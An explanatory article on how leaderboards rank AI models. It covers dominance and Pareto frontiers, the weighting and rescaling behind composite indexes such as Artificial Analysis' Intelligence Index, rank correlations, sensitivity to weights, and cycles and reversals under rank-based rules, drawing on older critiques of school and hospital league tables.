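# League-table rankings of AI models: what a single order hides and when it helps a decision

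## What a league table of AI models is and what it leaves out

A league table of AI models is a published list that ranks models in a single order from best to worst. People in the field mostly call it a leaderboard. The older name comes from sport, where every club in a league plays the same game and earns the same kind of points. AI models have no shared contest of this kind. One writes better code, another translates better, and a third does both a little worse at a tenth of the price, but whoever makes the table still has to rank one above another.

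A row in the table, here called an entry, almost always stands for a model in a particular configuration. In *All evaluations*, a set of tables from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, one entry from fall 2026 is "Claude Opus 5.5 (Max, Default Fallback)". This is Anthropic's model at its highest effort setting, with a fallback model. The same model at a lower setting would be a different entry with a different score.

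The scores come from benchmarks, which are standard tests given to many models in the same form, such as a fixed set of exam questions or programming tasks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: the tasks, the standard datasets, the metrics that turn a model's answers into numbers, and a public leaderboard. A score is one of these numbers, often the percentage of tasks the model got right.

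One of the two main ways to turn raw results into a single order is to average test scores. Artificial Analysis takes a weighted average of nine tests, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. HELM, a Stanford University project, has averaged different things at different times. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023), HELM ranked models by mean win rate, which is the share of comparisons with the other listed models that a model wins, averaged over tests. The table in Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (December 2025) reports plain mean scores.

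The other way is to ask people. On Arena, a website formerly named Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, visitors see two answers from unnamed models and vote for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site then uses the votes to give each model a Bradley–Terry score. The difference between two models' scores gives the chance that voters prefer one to the other.

### Which pairs an order can settle

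A model's profile is the full set of its scores on the separate tests, before any averaging. For example, three invented models might each take two tests scored out of 100.

| Model | Coding | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 75 |
| C | 80 | 50 |

A beats C on both tests, so anyone who wants higher scores on them should prefer A, whatever they plan to do with the model. A dominates C, which means that A is at least as good on every attribute considered and better on at least one. Dominance requires no value judgement beyond "more is better".

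B scores 20 points lower than A on coding but 15 points higher on translation. Which is better depends on the user's needs, so a software firm could reasonably prefer A and a translation agency B. To put them in a single order, the ranker has to decide how much each test counts. Let coding have weight *w* and translation the remaining 1 − *w*. A's average is then 90*w* + 60(1 − *w*) and B's is 70*w* + 75(1 − *w*), so A ranks above B once *w* exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. The same calculation puts C above B once *w* exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71. The order is therefore B, A, C when *w* is below 3/7; A, B, C when it is between 3/7 and 5/7; and A, C, B when it is above 5/7. No choice of weights produces the other three possible orders, all of which put C above A.

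Dominance alone gives what mathematicians call a partial order. It is consistent (if A is above C and C is above D, then A is above D), but it leaves some pairs unranked. A league table is a total order, which ranks every pair. In *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, Rodemann and Blocher (2024) compare training algorithms on several criteria at once and object that the usual ways of combining results cannot represent incomparability. In the invented example, dominance establishes only that A is above C, and B is comparable with neither. The entries that no other entry dominates, here A and B, form the Pareto frontier.

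In *PerfArena*, Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) compared 13 current models in November 2026. They had each model solve 99 programming problems from LeetCode in seven languages, then measured the running time, energy use and peak memory of the correct programs. They kept the three measurements separate because speed matters most for a cloud service and energy for a mobile device. They counted one model as dominating another if it was significantly better on at least one measurement and significantly worse on none. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra dominated 11 of the other 12 models. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which did not differ significantly from GPT-6 Astra on any measurement. A developer who cares only about these three properties can therefore rule out those 11 models without deciding how to weight the three measurements.

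A model can also be on the frontier because there is too little evidence to rule it out. On a second set of ten heavier programs, GLM-5.3 Flash solved only 22 of 70 tasks. That was too few for the statistical tests to distinguish it from GPT-6 Astra, so it still had a place on the frontier.

Dominance holds only for the attributes on the list. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Luna are among the 11 dominated models, and their LeetCode programs took 1.23 times as long to run as GPT-6 Astra's, but a correct solution from either cost about a twelfth as much as one from GPT-6 Astra. When price is added to the list, GPT-6 Astra no longer dominates either of them.

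Adding tests makes dominance rarer. If each test ordered models independently, like a coin toss, the probability that one of any two models dominated the other on *d* tests would be 2^(1−*d*), or one half for two tests and 1 in 256 for nine. Real tests agree much more often than that (fast programs mostly also used little energy), which is why one model could dominate so many others.

Ties raise a smaller problem. If two models tie on coding and one is better at translation, the usual definition of the frontier excludes the weaker translator, though a user who only writes code has no reason to. Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, therefore drop a model only if another beats it on every attribute. Even this more lenient rule left only three models on the frontier when they applied it to coding, mathematics and instruction-following in Arena votes collected up to July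 2025. The rule does not pick a winner among those three.

### What the order drops

Someone who sees only positions loses three things. The first is the size of the gaps. Two tables of three models might have these scores:

- 90, 89, 60
- 90, 61, 60

Both tables give the order first, second, third. The runner-up is practically as good as the winner in the upper table and practically as bad as third place in the lower one. Gaps in real rankings are uneven too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the Arena scores of six companies in March 2026. Anthropic led with 1,503 points, followed by xAI with 1,495 and Google with 1,494. OpenAI was fourth with 1,481, ahead of Alibaba with 1,449 and DeepSeek with 1,424. Second and third place were one point apart, while fourth and fifth were 32 points apart. Newer models have since made these scores out of date.

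The profile behind the position goes as well. Consider two models with scores on two tests:

- 96 and 56, average 76
- 75 and 75, average 75

The higher-ranked model scores 19 points lower on the second skill, so it is the worse choice for anyone who needs that skill. In the LeetCode results of Rua and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra wrote the fastest code overall and in five of the seven languages, but Claude Opus 5.5 led in Python and PHP. Further down the ranking, Gemini 3.8 Flash placed second in C++ and tenth in Python. Its C++ rank would be a poor reason for a Python programmer to choose it, and a single overall rank would not show the difference between the two languages.

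A table built from votes loses the profile even earlier. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) points out that the statistical model fitted to the votes assumes from the start that each AI model has one underlying quality, the same for every user.

Finally there is uncertainty. A score is an estimate from a limited number of questions or votes, and another sample would have given a somewhat different number. Compare:

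- 71 ± 1 against 68 ± 1
- 71 ± 5 against 68 ± 5

Both lines show the same order, but the plausible ranges are separate in the upper line and overlap for most of their length in the lower one, where the second model may well be the better one. In fall 2026 the top three entries on GDPval-AA, an Artificial Analysis test of the documents and other work models produce, scored 1,866, 1,857 and 1,856, each with a margin of about 26 points either way. Those scores give almost no reason to prefer the first to the third.

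### The older quarrel over schools and surgeons

Statisticians argued about league tables decades before there were AI models to rank. By the mid-1990s the British government was publishing each school's exam results, and newspapers tended to immediately turn such figures into rankings. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) examined data on schools and hospitals in *League Tables and Their Limitations* and concluded that official support for such tables was misplaced.

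They argued, in part, that raw results measure the wrong thing. Pupils who arrive with good marks tend to leave with good marks, so a school's average depends heavily on which pupils it admits. In data on 325 schools and colleges and 21,654 students, average results in A-levels, the exams that English students take at about 18, had a correlation of only 0.59 with estimates adjusted for the students' earlier results. Some schools that ranked low on raw results did well on the adjusted estimate.

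Adjustment made the comparison fairer but not precise. In a random sample of 75 of those institutions, the two authors found that about two-thirds of all possible pairs still could not be separated statistically after adjustment. They thought a ranking might still help pick out a few extreme cases for a closer look, but could not be used to judge any one school.

The same thing happened when New York State published named surgeons' death rates after heart bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients had been. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter took 17 of the 87 surgeons and simulated many plausible sets of true death rates, ranking the surgeons again each time. A surgeon's rank interval is the range of positions they held across these simulations. The intervals were so wide that only five of the 17 clearly belonged in the upper or lower half. Earlier reviewers of the programme had noticed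 that 46% of surgeons switched halves within one year and had blamed the risk adjustment. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter considered this the expected result of ranking people who perform about equally well.

They also described how hospitals can game their adjusted death rates by recording patients as sicker on arrival. After the New York programme began, the share of patients reported to have congestive heart failure rose from 1.7% in 1989 to 7.6% in 1991.

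Later work was mostly more critical. Marshall and Spiegelhalter, in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, called institutional ranks "extremely unreliable statistical summaries of performance". Simulations reported in *The problem with composite indicators* suggest that around 30% of US hospitals could change their official star rating from one year to the next by chance alone. Goldstein and Leckie (2008), in *School League Tables*, argued that the tables do not give parents the information they need and should no longer be published.

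Not all of this carries over to AI. In one local authority that Goldstein and Spiegelhalter examined, a school had between 8 and 81 exam candidates a year and could not add more. A tester of AI models can write more questions or run the test again, so sampling error is easier to reduce. The problem of intake does have a counterpart. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that testers no longer know what a model saw in training, so a worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. Hardt proposes training every model on the same task-specific material before comparing them, much as the statisticians adjusted for earlier grades.

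### The case for ranking anyway

People who must choose a model need a summary. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced HELM, measured 98 combinations of task and metric. At that rate, a table of the 37 models HELM listed a year later would hold more than 3,600 numbers, and hardly anyone choosing a model would read them. A ranking is much easier to use because the reader doesn't need to know what the tests contain or what a point on the scale is worth. Artificial Analysis defends its index on these grounds, describing it as a helpful synthesis that may not apply directly to every use.

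Ranking models also has a scientific justification, which is stronger than convenience. Hardt reports in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that in the image-recognition research of the 2010s, accuracy figures did not carry over from one dataset to another, but the order of the models largely did. On that record, leaving out the exact scores removed the part of the result that was less likely to hold on other datasets. Hardt does not extend the claim to today's tables, which combine many different tasks and are less stable.

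Goldstein and Spiegelhalter called comparison "an extremely important activity" and wanted any published table to come with a warning about its use. They objected to reading fine distinctions into a ranking that could not support them.

### Measuring how far two orders agree

A rank correlation measures how closely the order of models on one test matches their order on another. It ranges from −1, when one order is the exact reverse of the other, to 1, when they are the same. If one test ranks four models W, X, Y, Z and another ranks them W, X, Z, Y, the orders differ only in the last two places, so the correlation is positive but less than 1.

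Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. Four models make six pairs, and the two tests agree on the order of five and disagree on one (Y and Z). Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which here is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Tau is easier to interpret when converted to the share of pairs on which the tests agree, (1 + tau)/2, which here is 5/6.

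Spearman's rho depends on *d*, the number of places each model moves between the two rankings. For *n* models, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)). Y and Z each move one place, so the squares add up to 2 and rho is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Because the distances are squared, one long move lowers rho more than several short moves adding up to the same distance. If the second test had ranked the models Z, W, X, Y, tau would be 0 and rho would be −0.2.

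Rua and colleagues used tau to test whether the programming language changes the order of models by speed. Tau between two languages averaged 0.50, which means that three-quarters of the pairs of models were in the same order in both languages and one-quarter were in the opposite order. When they shuffled the language labels to remove any real effect of language, tau rose to 0.72. The language therefore did affect the order, though part of the disagreement was noise.

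Tau and rho give no extra weight to the top of the table. In the four-model example, swapping W and X instead of Y and Z would leave tau at 0.67 and rho at 0.8 but change the winner. In a table of 20 models, swapping only the top two gives a tau of 0.99 between the old and new orders. Two tables can therefore have a very high rank correlation and still differ in first place, the only position that matters to someone buying just the top model.

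## How a weighted average turns many scores into one order

To compute a weighted average, the ranker multiplies each test score by that test's weight, which is its share of the total, and adds up the results. The ranker has to make several choices first, and when models score close together, those choices decide which one ranks first. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis is a good example because the company publishes its weights and many of the separate scores.

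### The nine tests of the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the index on October 27, 2026. The nine tests fall into four categories, and each category counts for 25% of the total.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Best score at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long office projects with many source files | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 1,812 Elo |
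| | AutomationBench-AA | Automate workflows in business software | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon, 78% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long documents | 5% | Muse Wonder Full, 33% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change the code of real open-source projects | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks by typing commands to a computer | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research workflows | 15% | GPT-6 Astra, 63% |
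| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% | GPT-6 Astra, 72% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions or admit ignorance | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer very hard exam questions | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points, and GPT-6 Astra came second with 57. Yet Opus led only three of the nine tests, and five other models led the other six. Some of those five were well down the overall table. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but a total of 46, 12 points below Opus.

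The published scores show where some of the points came from. Opus scored 46% on FrontierCode, which at a weight of 15% is worth 6.9 index points. Its 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science added 8.9 points, its 61% on CritPt 6.1 and its 68% on HLE-Diamond 6.8. Those four tests carry half the weight and gave Opus about 28.7 points. GPT-6 Astra got about 29.4 from the same four, so Opus owed its first place to the other five. (The sum is approximate, since Astra's CritPt score came from a slightly lower effort setting than its index entry.)

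Opus soon lost first place. By November 17, Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 was leading and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second, five points above GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon had 60 points and Opus 5.5 had 59. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists Fable 5.2 at 65. It doesn't lead on every benchmark either, since GPT-6.2 Astra has the best score on Terminal-Bench-Science.

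### Putting unlike scores on one scale

Eight of the nine tests produce percentages. The ninth, AA-Briefcase, produces Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess, by comparing two models' work side by side on task success, quality of analysis and presentation. Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful, and the scale has no natural zero or maximum. Applying a 15% weight directly to a rating of 1,812 would add 272 points to an index meant to have a maximum of 100.

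The ranker therefore has to convert the ratings, usually by choosing a floor and a ceiling and computing 100 × (rating − floor)/(ceiling − floor). If the floor were 0 and the ceiling 2,000, a 100-point Elo gap between two models would become 5 points on the new scale, or 0.75 index points at a weight of 15%. Raising the floor to 1,000 would double the gap to 1.5 index points, so the test would have twice the influence on the index at the same 15% weight.

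Elo ratings also drift as new models join the comparison. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) re-anchored the AA-Briefcase scale to make ratings more stable. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a gallery of models with their index profiles, notes that the company also freezes the rating used in a model's total. The rating on the model's page can change afterwards, so a total recomputed from the published component scores may differ slightly from the official one.

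Percentages are not always comparable either. GDP.pdf gives credit for an answer only if it meets every criterion that experts wrote for the task. Its 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria, or about 13 each. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about a third of the tasks. The leader's 33% may therefore reflect much better work than 33% on an exam would.

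A smaller ranking has another conversion problem. *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 800 financial questions that required them to look up data with software tools, then averaged nine metrics with equal weights. Three metrics run from 0 to 1, and the other six are grades from 1 to 5 assigned by an AI judge. *FinTrace* divided the grades by five, so the worst grade still earns 0.2. Counting the worst grade as zero would lower the last-place model's total from 0.41 to 0.29, but the order of all 13 would stay the same.

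### How much weight it takes to change the winner

FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science each count for 15% of the Intelligence Index, and the two October leaders split them:

| | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench-Science | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 59 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42 | 63 | 57 |

Suppose the ranker moves a share *d* of the total weight from the first test to the second. Opus gains (59 − 46)*d* = 13*d* index points and Astra gains (63 − 42)*d* = 21*d*. Opus's one-point lead becomes 1 + 13*d* − 21*d* = 1 − 8*d*, which is zero when *d* is 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points of weight.

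Such a large change would leave FrontierCode with 2.5% of the total weight and Terminal-Bench-Science with 27.5%, which few rankers would call a reasonable balance. A smaller change is enough between other benchmarks. Opus was 4 points ahead on HLE-Diamond and 11 points behind on CritPt, so moving weight *d* from the first to the second changes its overall lead to 1 − 15*d*. Moving about 6.7 percentage points would erase the lead.

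The published scores are rounded, so a 58 can stand for anything from 57.5 to 58.5 and a 57 for anything from 56.5 to 57.5. The true lead was therefore between 0 and 2 points. If it was near zero, almost any shift of weight toward Terminal-Bench-Science would have put Astra first, but if it was more than about 1.2 points, even moving all of FrontierCode's 15% there would not have been enough.

The same calculation works for any two models and any two tests. Let *L* be the leader's margin in the total, *a* its advantage on the test that loses weight and *b* its deficit on the test that gains weight. The shift that brings the two models level is

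*d* = *L*/(*a* + *b*).

Changing the weights can more easily reverse the order of two models when their weighted averages are close, or when each model scores much higher than the other on some tests. If the leader scores at least as high as the other model on every test, no set of weights can put it behind.

### A small weight and a large difference

AA-Omniscience contributes two scores to the index. Accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, counts for 10%. Non-hallucination, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate, counts for 5%. The hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

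In November Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its cheaper sibling GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. In late October it had reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A model with a rate of 59% guesses more often than not when it should admit ignorance, while one with a rate of 4% almost never does. For someone who uses a model to look up facts and can't check each one, this may be the most important difference between Astra and Argon. In the index, that 55-point gap is worth 55 × 0.05 = 2.75 points. An 18-point advantage on FrontierCode would cancel it almost exactly in the index, though a reader would consider that advantage more than enough to make up for the gap.

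Within the test, accuracy counts twice as much as non-hallucination, so one extra percentage point of correct answers offsets a two-point increase in the hallucination rate.

The weighting also shrinks the effect of improvements on the total. In *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At the index's current weight, that drop of 41 percentage points would add only about 2 points to the total.

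Even so, 2.75 points is more than the gap between first and second place in October. A test with a small official weight can affect the order a good deal if models' scores on it differ enough.

### Effective weight

The order depends only on the differences between totals. If every model scored 95% on a test, the test would add the same amount to every total and not affect the ranking, even with a weight of 30%. A test's influence on the order, called its effective weight, grows with both its official weight and the spread of its scores.

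Two FinTrace metrics each have a weight of one-ninth but affect the overall score very differently. Tool-calling F1, which measures whether a model picked the right tools, ranged from 0.109 to 0.896. The redundancy score, which measures whether a model avoided making the same call twice, ranged from 0.906 to 1.000. The gap between the worst and best models therefore accounts for 0.087 in the overall score for tool-calling F1, but only 0.010 for redundancy. When Cao and colleagues left out the redundancy score, none of the 13 models changed place.

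A ranker can change a test's effective weight by choosing which questions to keep. The full version of CritPt has 70 physics problems. The index uses only 40 of them, because seven leading models had solved the other 30 in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are 11 points apart on the 40 hard problems. If both solved all 30 easy ones, they would be 6.3 points apart on the full 70. Dropping the easy problems thus raises the contribution of Astra's lead on CritPt from about 0.6 to 1.1 index points, though the test's official weight is 10% either way.

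This is reasonable because problems that every leading model solves don't show which is better. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a science exam, from the index in September because models had saturated it, scoring so close to the maximum that the test could hardly separate them. But the choice also determines which models' strengths count for more.

Rescaling every test to have the same spread would bring the effective weights closer to the official ones, but each test's scale would then depend on which models are in the table.

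### Compensation and the weakest link

In an average, a high score on one test makes up for a low score on another, a property called compensation. Mistral Large 4, for example, had a total of 26.0 in Raschka's snapshot of the index. Its category scores were 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. A model with 26 in all four categories would have the same total but twice the science score.

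In FinTrace, the last-placed model, Qwen-3.5-9B, had perfect scores for efficiency and for avoiding redundant calls. Cao and colleagues attribute such scores to models that call very few tools or the wrong ones, and so look efficient while doing shallow work. Those two scores supplied more than half of Qwen's total of 0.412, so Qwen got credit in the average for work it hadn't done.

Within some of its tests, Artificial Analysis limits how far good work can make up for a failure. On FrontierCode, an attempt that fails any blocking check gets zero, however good the rest of the code is. AutomationBench-AA gives no credit for a task in which the model breaks a safety rule. In the overall index, however, a high score on any of the nine tests can offset a low score on any other.

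The opposite approach is to rank each model by its lowest score. Many rules lie in between. The previous section compared one model that scored 96 and 56 with another that scored 75 on both tests. Let *p* be the weight on a model's lower score, whichever test that is. The first model gets 96 − 40*p*, and the second gets 75 for any *p*. The first wins with equal weights, but the second wins once *p* passes 0.525. When *p* is 1, only the lowest score counts, and the second model wins by 75 to 56.

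Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, argue that rankers should state where on this range their rule lies. They recommend the lowest score as the default only where safety is at stake and where one failure undermines the rest, as when a clearly written answer is false. They consider it reasonable for one ability to offset another when the two are independent, such as English and Spanish.

In July 2026 they compared the two extremes, ranking by mean score and ranking by lowest score, on public HELM results. On HELM Capabilities, which has 22 models and five tests, the two orders had a Spearman's rho of 0.87. Four models were in both top fives, but some moved by up to eight places. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 5th by mean score to 12th by lowest score because it scored only 0.28 on Omni-MATH, a test of competition mathematics.

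The change was larger on HELM Lite, which covers 54 models and ten tests. Rho was 0.89, slightly higher than before, but one model moved 21 places. The two rules' top fives had no model in common, so a buyer who looked only at the leaders would have seen different models under each.

Differences in scale between the tests probably explain part of that result. The lowest score among the top models on HELM Lite was about 0.26, for translation. Translation is scored with BLEU, which counts how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. Even good translations tend to score low because they can use different words from the reference, so a low BLEU score doesn't show that a model is worse at translation than at mathematics. If translation is nearly always a model's lowest score, ranking models by their lowest score is close to ranking them by translation alone.

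Applying the same rule to the FinTrace scores supports this reading. Their scales are more alike, and no model would move by more than two places. But GPT-5.4 would rise from third to first, because its lowest score is 0.578, compared with 0.530 for Claude Opus 4.6.

### When the weights matter

Cao and colleagues also tested whether their order depended on how they averaged. They left out each of the nine metrics in turn, gave groups of metrics equal weight and replaced the mean with the median. Kendall's tau between the new order and the published one was never below 0.974, which means that at most one of the 78 pairs of models changed places. The same three models ranked in the top three every time.

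This is evidence against the idea that any composite ranking is an artifact of its weights. The order held partly because the winner, Claude Opus 4.6, dominated eight of the other 12 models, so no weighting could put any of those eight first. Opus led third-placed GPT-5.4 by about 0.05. The most effective single change for closing that gap would be to move weight from logical progression, where Opus had its largest advantage, to the pass rate, where it had its largest deficit. This would take about 22 percentage points of weight, but logical progression carries only 11.

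Further down, the totals were closer. Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, in eighth and ninth place, were 0.004 apart and swapped in several of the variations.

FinTrace was also an easy case, because scores like its own tend to agree. Its models ranged from the best commercial systems of the time to one small enough to run on a single machine. All nine metrics described the same financial tasks, and the same AI judge produced six of them. The Intelligence Index, by contrast, covers physics, programming and office work, and its top models are much closer in ability.

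The changes to the index in September 2026 come closer to testing that harder case. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* gives the model 61 points under version 4.1.1, and on September 3 the company described its performance as similar to GPT-5.6 Sol's. The next day, version 4.2 added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, dropped GPQA Diamond and changed the weights. Astra was then 4 points ahead of Sol. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* records that version 4.3 followed on September 7, replacing a banking test with AutomationBench-AA and upgrading Terminal-Bench. Two days later, Astra led Sol by 6 points.

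Astra did better than Sol on the new tests, scoring 59% to Sol's 40% on the upgraded Terminal-Bench and 69% to Sol's 60% on AutomationBench-AA. It also tied at 53 points with Claude Fable 5.1, which had ranked first under version 4.2. Astra's position had improved even though its score had fallen by 8 points. In version 5, Astra had 57 points and Fable 5.1 had no more than 55.

These updates changed questions and grading as well as weights, so they don't isolate the effect of the weights, but they do show how much the mix of tests matters when the leading models have different strengths. Leaving out a test gives it a weight of zero, which is usually the biggest weighting decision a ranker makes.

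### Publishing the parts and testing the weights

No set of weights is correct for everyone, but some are better justified than others. The Intelligence Index's four equal categories are simple, but nothing suggests that science makes up exactly a quarter of what people need from a model. For its indexes of single occupations, Artificial Analysis instead weights abilities by how often they are used in the work. Its finance and accounting index gives 30% to business knowledge, 30% to multi-step office tasks and 20% to reasoning. Someone who disagrees with those figures can at least check them against the job.

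Publishing the separate scores lets readers see where a total comes from. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down another composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 in the part of the index based on software engineering.

A ranker that freezes an Elo rating for use in the total should publish the frozen value, the floor and the ceiling along with the current rating. Otherwise, outsiders can't reproduce the total or work out how different weights would change it.

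Checking how sensitive a ranking is takes very little work, because the ranker only has to recombine scores it already has. It can leave out one test at a time, as Cao and colleagues did, and try the lowest score as well as the mean. For adjacent models near the top of the table, it can also publish the smallest shift of weight that would reverse their order. In October, the ranker could have noted beside the top two entries that moving about 7 percentage points of weight from HLE-Diamond to CritPt would put GPT-6 Astra level with Claude Opus 5.5.

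## Why combining ranks can produce cycles and reversals

Before averaging scores, a ranker has to put them on one scale, and the choice of scale can affect the result. The ranker can avoid this choice by keeping only the order of the models on each test. The ranker then needs to know only which model scored higher, not how many exam marks a point of translation quality is worth.

Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) explained in *HELM Lite* that they ranked models by mean win rate because their tests used different metrics, and averaging such metrics would be "dubious semantically". They acknowledged the drawback that a model's mean win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison.

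### Three rules that use only ranks

Pairwise majority takes two models at a time. If A beats B on more tests than B beats A, then A goes above B.

A model's average rank is the mean of its places across all the tests, where 1 is the best place. The French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed an equivalent rule in 1781. With *n* models, the best on each test earns *n* − 1 points, the next earns *n* − 2, and so on down to zero for the last. The model with the highest total wins.

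Mean win rate gives the same order as average rank when no test has ties. A model in place *r* on a test beats *n* − *r* of the other *n* − 1 models, so its win rate on that test is (*n* − *r*)/(*n* − 1). Its mean win rate over all tests is therefore (*n* − *r̄*)/(*n* − 1), where *r̄* is its average rank. Since *n* is the same for every model, a better average rank always means a higher mean win rate.

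Averaging models' ranks can order them differently from averaging their scores. HELM Long Context (Stanford CRFM, September 2025) orders 11 models by their mean score on five tests of reading very long texts. GPT-4.1 came first, GPT-4.1 mini second and Llama 4 Maverick fifth. By average rank, GPT-4.1 would stay first, but Llama 4 Maverick would be second and GPT-4.1 mini fifth.

| Test | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Maverick |
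|---|---|---|
| RULER SQuAD | 0.82 (3rd) | 0.78 (tied 4th) |
| RULER HotPotQA | 0.64 (2nd) | 0.55 (tied 5th) |
| ∞Bench En.MC | 0.82 (tied 8th) | 0.89 (3rd) |
| ∞Bench En.Sum | 0.160 (4th) | 0.161 (3rd) |
| OpenAI-MRCR | 0.208 (5th) | 0.215 (3rd) |
| Mean score | 0.530 | 0.519 |
| Average rank | 4.5 | 3.8 |

On OpenAI-MRCR, Maverick's lead of 0.007 counts as two places because GPT-4.1 scored in between. On RULER SQuAD, mini's larger lead of 0.04 counts as only one and a half (two models that tie for fourth are each ranked 4.5). Average rank ignores the size of a gap and counts only the models that fall inside it. Each test had only 100 examples, so a lead of 0.007 could easily be chance.

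Mean win rate is harder to rig, though. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it first. On BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 tasks and results for 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under mean win rate, 13 under a plain average and 12 under pairwise majority. Pairwise majority is easier to rig because a model that tops half the tasks can't lose a majority vote to any other, however badly it does on the rest.

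### A cycle on a logic exam

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, studied HELM's results for older models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. For each subject, they compared models on accuracy, time per answer and answer length, counting faster and shorter answers as better. On Formal Logic, three of the models had these results:

| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
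|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, even though the first two results imply that GPT-4 should rank above GPT-3.5. Whichever model is ranked first, another one beats it on two of the three metrics. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in elections in 1785.

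Average rank doesn't separate the three models either, because each has one first, one second and one third place, for an average of 2. Giving the metrics different weights in the majority vote doesn't help much. As long as each metric has less than half the total weight, any two outweigh the third and the cycle remains. If one metric has more than half the weight, it alone determines every comparison.

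GPT-4 is 25 percentage points more accurate than GPT-3.5, while its answers are less than a fifth of a character longer and take 0.08 seconds more. Given these scores, few people with logic problems to solve would hesitate to choose GPT-4, but pairwise majority uses only the ranks, so it gives each difference one vote.

Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects, but they used a loose criterion. A subject counted if any three of six metrics produced a cycle among any three of the 22 models, which allows about 30,000 combinations per subject. They also tested 83 selected groups of three to nine models on accuracy, time and length alone. Pairwise majority gave a consistent order in 3,825 of 4,731 cases, or 81%. So cycles are easy to find by searching for them, but most short lists don't have one, even when the metrics measure quite different things.

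### How a third model reverses two others

Average rank and mean win rate never produce cycles, because they give each model a single number. But the order of two models can depend on a third. Suppose A beats B on three of five tests, and a ranker then adds a model C:

| | Tests 1 to 3 | Tests 4 and 5 | Win rate of A | Win rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without C | A, B | B, A | 60% | 40% |
| With C | A, B, C | B, C, A | 60% | 70% |

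C loses to B on every test, yet adding C moves B from second place to first, even though A's and B's own results have not changed. The company behind B could cause this reversal by entering a weaker version of its own model.

Gordienko and colleagues found a reversal in the MMLU results for High School World History. They took the 15 most accurate models and ranked them by average rank on accuracy, time and length. Claude 3 Opus was third, Qwen1.5 fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth. Then they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude 3 Opus lost a place on time and GPT-3.5 did not. Qwen1.5 moved up to third and GPT-3.5 to fourth, while Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth. They repeated the exercise for all 57 subjects, and in 44 of them at least one of the 105 pairs among the original 15 models switched order.

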